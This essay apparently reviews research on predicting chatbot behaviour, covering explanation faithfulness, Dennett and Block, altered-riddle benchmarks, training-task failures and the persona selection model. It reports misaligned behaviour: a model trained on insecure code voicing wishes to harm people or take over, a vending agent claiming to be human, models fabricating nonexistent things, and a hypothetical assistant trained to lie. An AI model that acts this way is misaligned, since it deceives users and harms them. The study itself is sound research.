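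The researchers make claims of different strengths. Chen and colleagues treat a reader's ability to predict a model's outputs from an explanation as a special case of faithfulness, in which the predictor must be human. They note that a full list of a model's numerical weights would be perfectly faithful but no help to a person. Mayne and colleagues say that explanations contain valuable information about how models decide, and describe a gain of 100 percent as perfect faithfulness. But they warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical, and leave open what happens when a model has a reason to mislead. They also consider only whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning correctly, not whether writing it helped the model reach its answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explicitly do not claim that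 explanations are faithful, since an explanation can improve prediction even if it was made up afterwards.

The evidence best supports that more cautious position. The results show that explanations contain information about how a model will behave in similar cases, which makes the explanations more likely to be faithful.

### Language models in place of readers

In their summary, Mayne and colleagues describe the metric as a measure of whether explanations help people predict a model, but every predictor in the study was a language model. Explanations raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 79 to 84 percent and Qwen 3 32B's from 65 to 77 percent, so the benefit depended on which model did the predicting. People might benefit more than either model did, or not at all.

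Other studies differ on how well language models can stand in for people. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied almost as well as people agreed with one another (kappas of 0.49 and 0.50), but that task mostly required following an argument. Hase and colleagues made predictions for 600 examples themselves and found that people were better at predicting people's answers and models at predicting models' answers, by about 13 percentage points on average.

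Hong and Roth compared how well people and language models use GPT-4's explanations to predict its answers to follow-up questions. The accuracy of 28 volunteers rose from 61.4 percent without the explanations to 63.4 percent with them, a normalized gain of about 5 percent. That is 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could be chance. With the explanations, a weaker language model improved by about 31 points and a stronger one by about 15. Some of that improvement may reflect a greater willingness to answer, because the language models could apparently decline to guess and the volunteers could not. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's prediction matched the person's only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

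The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. They did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them away from a correct prediction. For example, one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

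This experiment was small and used an older model, so people might gain more from the explanations Mayne and colleagues tested. But it does show that explanations can greatly improve a language model's predictions while barely improving people's. Testers who want to know whether explanations help people should therefore have people make the predictions, and should also record how confident those people are, as Block and Ragan recommended.

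## Predicting a chatbot by treating it as a person

Most people who use a chatbot can't explain how it works. They predict its replies by asking what a helpful, well-informed person would say in its place. A woman might tell a chatbot that her father has died and ask for help writing to his bank. She would expect condolences, a polite draft and perhaps a reminder to enclose the death certificate, and she would probably get them. In her mental model, the chatbot knows about banks and wants to help her.

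Her success could support the claim that treating a chatbot as a person is a useful way to predict it, at least in some situations. It could also support the claim that the chatbot really has beliefs and aims. Decades before chatbots could write such letters, philosophers were arguing about whether the second claim follows from the first.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do:

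- **Physical stance:** The predictor uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics, as a cook does who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner.
- **Design stance:** The predictor assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery.
- **Intentional stance:** The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly.

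The woman takes the intentional stance toward the chatbot. Dennett held that to be a believer in the fullest sense is to behave in a wide variety of ways that people can reliably predict by taking this stance.

Dennett did not count a lectern as having beliefs, even though its behavior fits the theory that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. The theory adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put.

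Many successful predictions about chatbots are weak evidence of belief. A user who expects the answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France may think that the chatbot believes this, or only that it tends to give right answers. She makes the same prediction either way. Ascribing a belief contributes more to the prediction if she mentions that she is a vegetarian, asks for a week of menus much later in the conversation, and correctly expects them to contain no chicken.

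Dennett also held that a system believes something if and only if the interpretation that best predicts its behavior includes that belief, so an interpretation can be useful without showing what the system believes. The valve theory of the thermostat was useful, but the feedback theory predicts a thermostat better. The person model of a chatbot must likewise be judged by whether it predicts better than other models.

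Treating a chatbot as a person would still be useful to someone who knew its mechanism. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict human behavior by tracking every particle. They could foresee the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares, but might not notice that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, an engineer who could calculate every step inside a chatbot might not notice that it would leave out the chicken no matter how the user had mentioned her diet.

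But Dennett separated this outward pattern from a possible inner one. He thought it beyond serious doubt that people's behavior follows a pattern of beliefs and desires. It is a further hypothesis that the brain contains a distinct state for each belief, with parts that correspond roughly to the words of a sentence. He expected some version of that hypothesis to prove true, mainly because nobody had thought of another way for a finite brain to handle so many different situations, but he insisted that it could be false without casting doubt on the outward pattern. So even on his generous view, successful prediction can show that a chatbot has beliefs without showing that it has a separate internal state for each one.

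### Block's machine of stored replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argued that behavior can't settle whether a system is intelligent, meaning that it has any thought or reason at all. He knew that machines can easily fool people. Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" might produce "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its abilities, so Block imagined a machine that nobody could expose.

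The programmers of Block's machine list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they choose what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the user replies with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

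Someone who knew Aunt Bertha well could predict this machine about as well as they could predict Bertha, by asking what Bertha believes and wants. Yet Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. He compared it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only passing each one's moves to the other.

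Nobody could build the machine. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

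According to Block, Dennett objected that an intelligent system must produce sensible replies without an exponentially growing search. Block answered that this concedes his point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on the system's internal processes. He added that human thinking might also involve exponential growth and only delay the point where it becomes unmanageable. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behavior shows it lacks intelligence and that its internal processes are irrelevant.

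Block's argument is good evidence that prediction alone doesn't prove intelligence, but it doesn't show that chatbots aren't intelligent. He ruled out only one extremely simple kind of processing, and said that Martians who thought by very different methods from ours could still be intelligent. No language model could store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so a chatbot must produce most of its replies in some other way, though it may have stored some of them.

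### Riddles without a trick

In a popular riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. The usual answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which removes the trick, because three days after Friday is Monday. They made 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and gave them to nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and to 100 people, who each answered six items.

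| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Someone who predicted the models' answers from her own experience would have expected them to struggle with the wrong half of the items. Most of the models' errors on altered riddles came from answering as if the trick were still there.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of every original riddle and asked it to complete the riddle word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. In these cases the models behaved a little like Block's machine, giving a stored answer instead of reasoning. But they also got half of the altered riddles right, and those answers were probably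 not in their training data.

This failure is common but not universal. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized most of the altered riddles as altered and scored 91 percent across both kinds. The researchers ran all nine models without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, so users who turn it on may see fewer such mistakes. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in logic puzzles. Eleven leading models of that year solved 25 famous puzzles almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on 149 altered versions, often giving the solution to the original.

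### Predicting failures from the training task

Researchers can also predict where a model will fail from the task its developers trained it on, instead of comparing it with a person. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that models would therefore do better when the task is common and the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

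Their argument uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output).

A coded message has only one correct decoding, so the first factor should determine the answer. But if the model's decoding is uncertain, several outputs remain possible, and the second factor favors the most ordinary text. GPT-4 was given the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with every letter shifted 12 places along the alphabet and asked to decode it. It answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

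GPT-4's accuracy varied as they had predicted:

| Task | Likely text or common task | Unlikely text or rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

Treating GPT-4 as a person does not explain these results well. People who can decode a message shifted by 13 letters know the method, so they should also manage a shift of two, but GPT-4 did much better with 13, the usual shift in online forums. People might also make more mistakes when reversing a meaningless string of words, but few who are nearly perfect on ordinary sentences would get almost half of the meaningless ones wrong, as GPT-4 did. McCoy and colleagues concluded that researchers should not evaluate language models as if they were human.

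Some of these failures have become less severe. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated several of the tests on o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. It handled most rare tasks about as well as common ones, and formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 percent accuracy. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. These results are two years old, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect in today's models.

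Considering a model's training task is a better way to predict where it will make mistakes than treating it as a person, but a worse way to predict what it will say. McCoy and colleagues predict that one kind of case is harder than another. To predict the reply to the woman's request for a letter, someone using their approach would have to ask what text usually follows such a request, which again means imagining what a person would write.

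### Films and methods that don't exist

The two approaches seem to give different predictions about things that don't exist. ChatGPT has reviewed nonexistent films in the voices of fictional characters known for their honesty. An honest character, played faithfully, should admit to never having heard of the film. Next-word prediction easily explains the reviews: people seldom post about films they haven't seen, so text about a film nearly always comes from someone with an opinion.

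A defender of the person model can say that ChatGPT was playing an honest character in a world where the film exists. That may be true, but it would have been harder to say before reading the review. If the defender can always choose an imaginary world that fits the reply, the explanation has the same fault as the theory of the lectern's beliefs.

Models still invent things. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models respond to questions about nonexistent concepts much as they do to questions about rare ones, whereas a careful expert would try to tell the two apart. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with requests for code that was theoretically impossible or relied on things that do not exist. Even the largest models sometimes made up what they needed with complete confidence. The three models that invented things least often expressed some doubt in 29 percent of those cases,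 compared with 4 percent for the two oldest models. A user who expects a model to act like an honest programmer would be surprised to see it point out a problem with a request and then carry it out anyway.

These inventions are clearer evidence against the person model than for next-word prediction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains such errors without relying on next-word prediction. *PhantomBench* links them to training that encourages models to answer when they are uncertain. A user could account for that by imagining a different person, such as a student who guesses on an exam because a blank answer earns no points.

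### The chatbot as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why treating a chatbot as a person helps users predict its replies. Language models are first trained to predict the next word. To predict how a story or an online argument will continue, a model has to represent what the people in it believe, want and intend, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", which refines one of these characters. Users mostly deal with the Assistant, so they can predict its replies by thinking about what sort of person the Assistant is.

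The idea is older than its name, and the three Anthropic researchers list several earlier versions, including a 2023 version by Shanahan and others. A shorter statement, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, describes the Assistant as pure role-play before further training begins.

On this account, people should be careful about whose beliefs they are describing. A novelist can write a convincing character who believes the earth is flat without believing it herself. Marks and colleagues consider it reasonable to ascribe beliefs and goals to the Assistant, but risky to ascribe them to the language model that produces its text.

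The account's best support comes from predictions that would be hard to make otherwise. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would slip security flaws into someone's code, since a malicious person might do both. A decent person might write insecure code if the user asked for it, so if this explanation is right, the effect should disappear in that case, and it did. They compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

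Users may still imagine the wrong person. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Someone who pictured a truthful, well-informed AI would not have predicted that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model drew on the human characters in its training data and simulated the Assistant as a literal human.

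Treating a chatbot as a person works less well for mistakes that no person would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, and then apologized and said yes. Proponents of this approach explain that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed, as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. This may well be right, but the account is hard to refute because any strange behavior can count as a poor performance of a humanlike character. McCoy and colleagues' approach has an advantage here because it identified many of the difficult cases in advance.

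### Evidence from inside the model

Evidence about a model's internals can support the claim that treating a chatbot as a person describes more than its outputs. Marks and colleagues cite experiments on patterns of internal activity that are strong when a model processes text in which people show sarcasm, secrecy or flattery. When researchers strengthen one of these patterns while the Assistant is replying, the Assistant shows the same trait. The model thus seems to produce the Assistant using some of the same internal machinery it uses to represent people in text.

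This is much better evidence about the model's internal workings than any number of correct predictions, though it concerns broad traits more than particular beliefs. Marks and colleagues also warn that mechanisms carried over from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than those that developed later. If so, researchers would find the humanlike mechanisms first and overestimate how much of the model they explain.

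One experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant character does not fully explain the model's outputs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks, a probability problem about dice and a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued it with the result that selected the dice problem 88 percent of the time and with the other result 1 percent of the time. In similar tests, the model before its later training usually gave the two results about equal probability. A user could easily predict that a decent assistant would prefer the dice problem, but it is less obvious why that preference should affect a coin flip that the user is reporting. The Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or the model itself may have acquired preferences.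 Marks and colleagues leave both possibilities open and say they are unsure how complete their account is.

### Who accepts the step from prediction to belief

The positions differ on how much a successful prediction can show:

| Position | Is successful prediction enough to show belief or intelligence? | Is it enough to show matching states inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Yes, if it is reliable, varied and better than rival interpretations | No, that is a separate hypothesis |
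| Block | No, because the wrong kind of processing could produce the same behavior | No |
| Marks and colleagues | It makes it reasonable to ascribe beliefs to the Assistant character, though not to the model | No, researchers also need evidence from inside |

So only Dennett accepts the step from prediction to belief outright, and his conditions are demanding. The person model meets them fairly well for letters and menus. It does worse on altered riddles, unlikely text and things that do not exist, where other models of the chatbot predict better. Dennett did not require perfection, since people are irrational and forgetful too. He thought that where the intentional stance stops predicting well, there may be no fact about exactly what someone believes. It seems natural to say the same about whether Claude Haiku 4.5 believes that 3 + 5 = 8.

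An example from Marks and colleagues shows why the disagreement can matter in practice. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It might learn to play an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Users would predict the same denial in both cases, but the character is lying only in the first.

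A tester might be able to tell the lying Alice from Bob by asking about the Olympics and some event of 2023 in the same message. Alice could answer the question about 2023, while Bob could not, unless the model switched characters halfway through. If no such question ever separated the two, Dennett's view seems to imply that neither description would be truer than the other. Block's reasoning suggests that the difference could still be real, because he thought inner processing can matter even when behavior never reveals it. A researcher with access to the model could look for the internal activity that accompanies deception in human text, which should appear when Alice denies knowing about the Olympics but not when Bob does.
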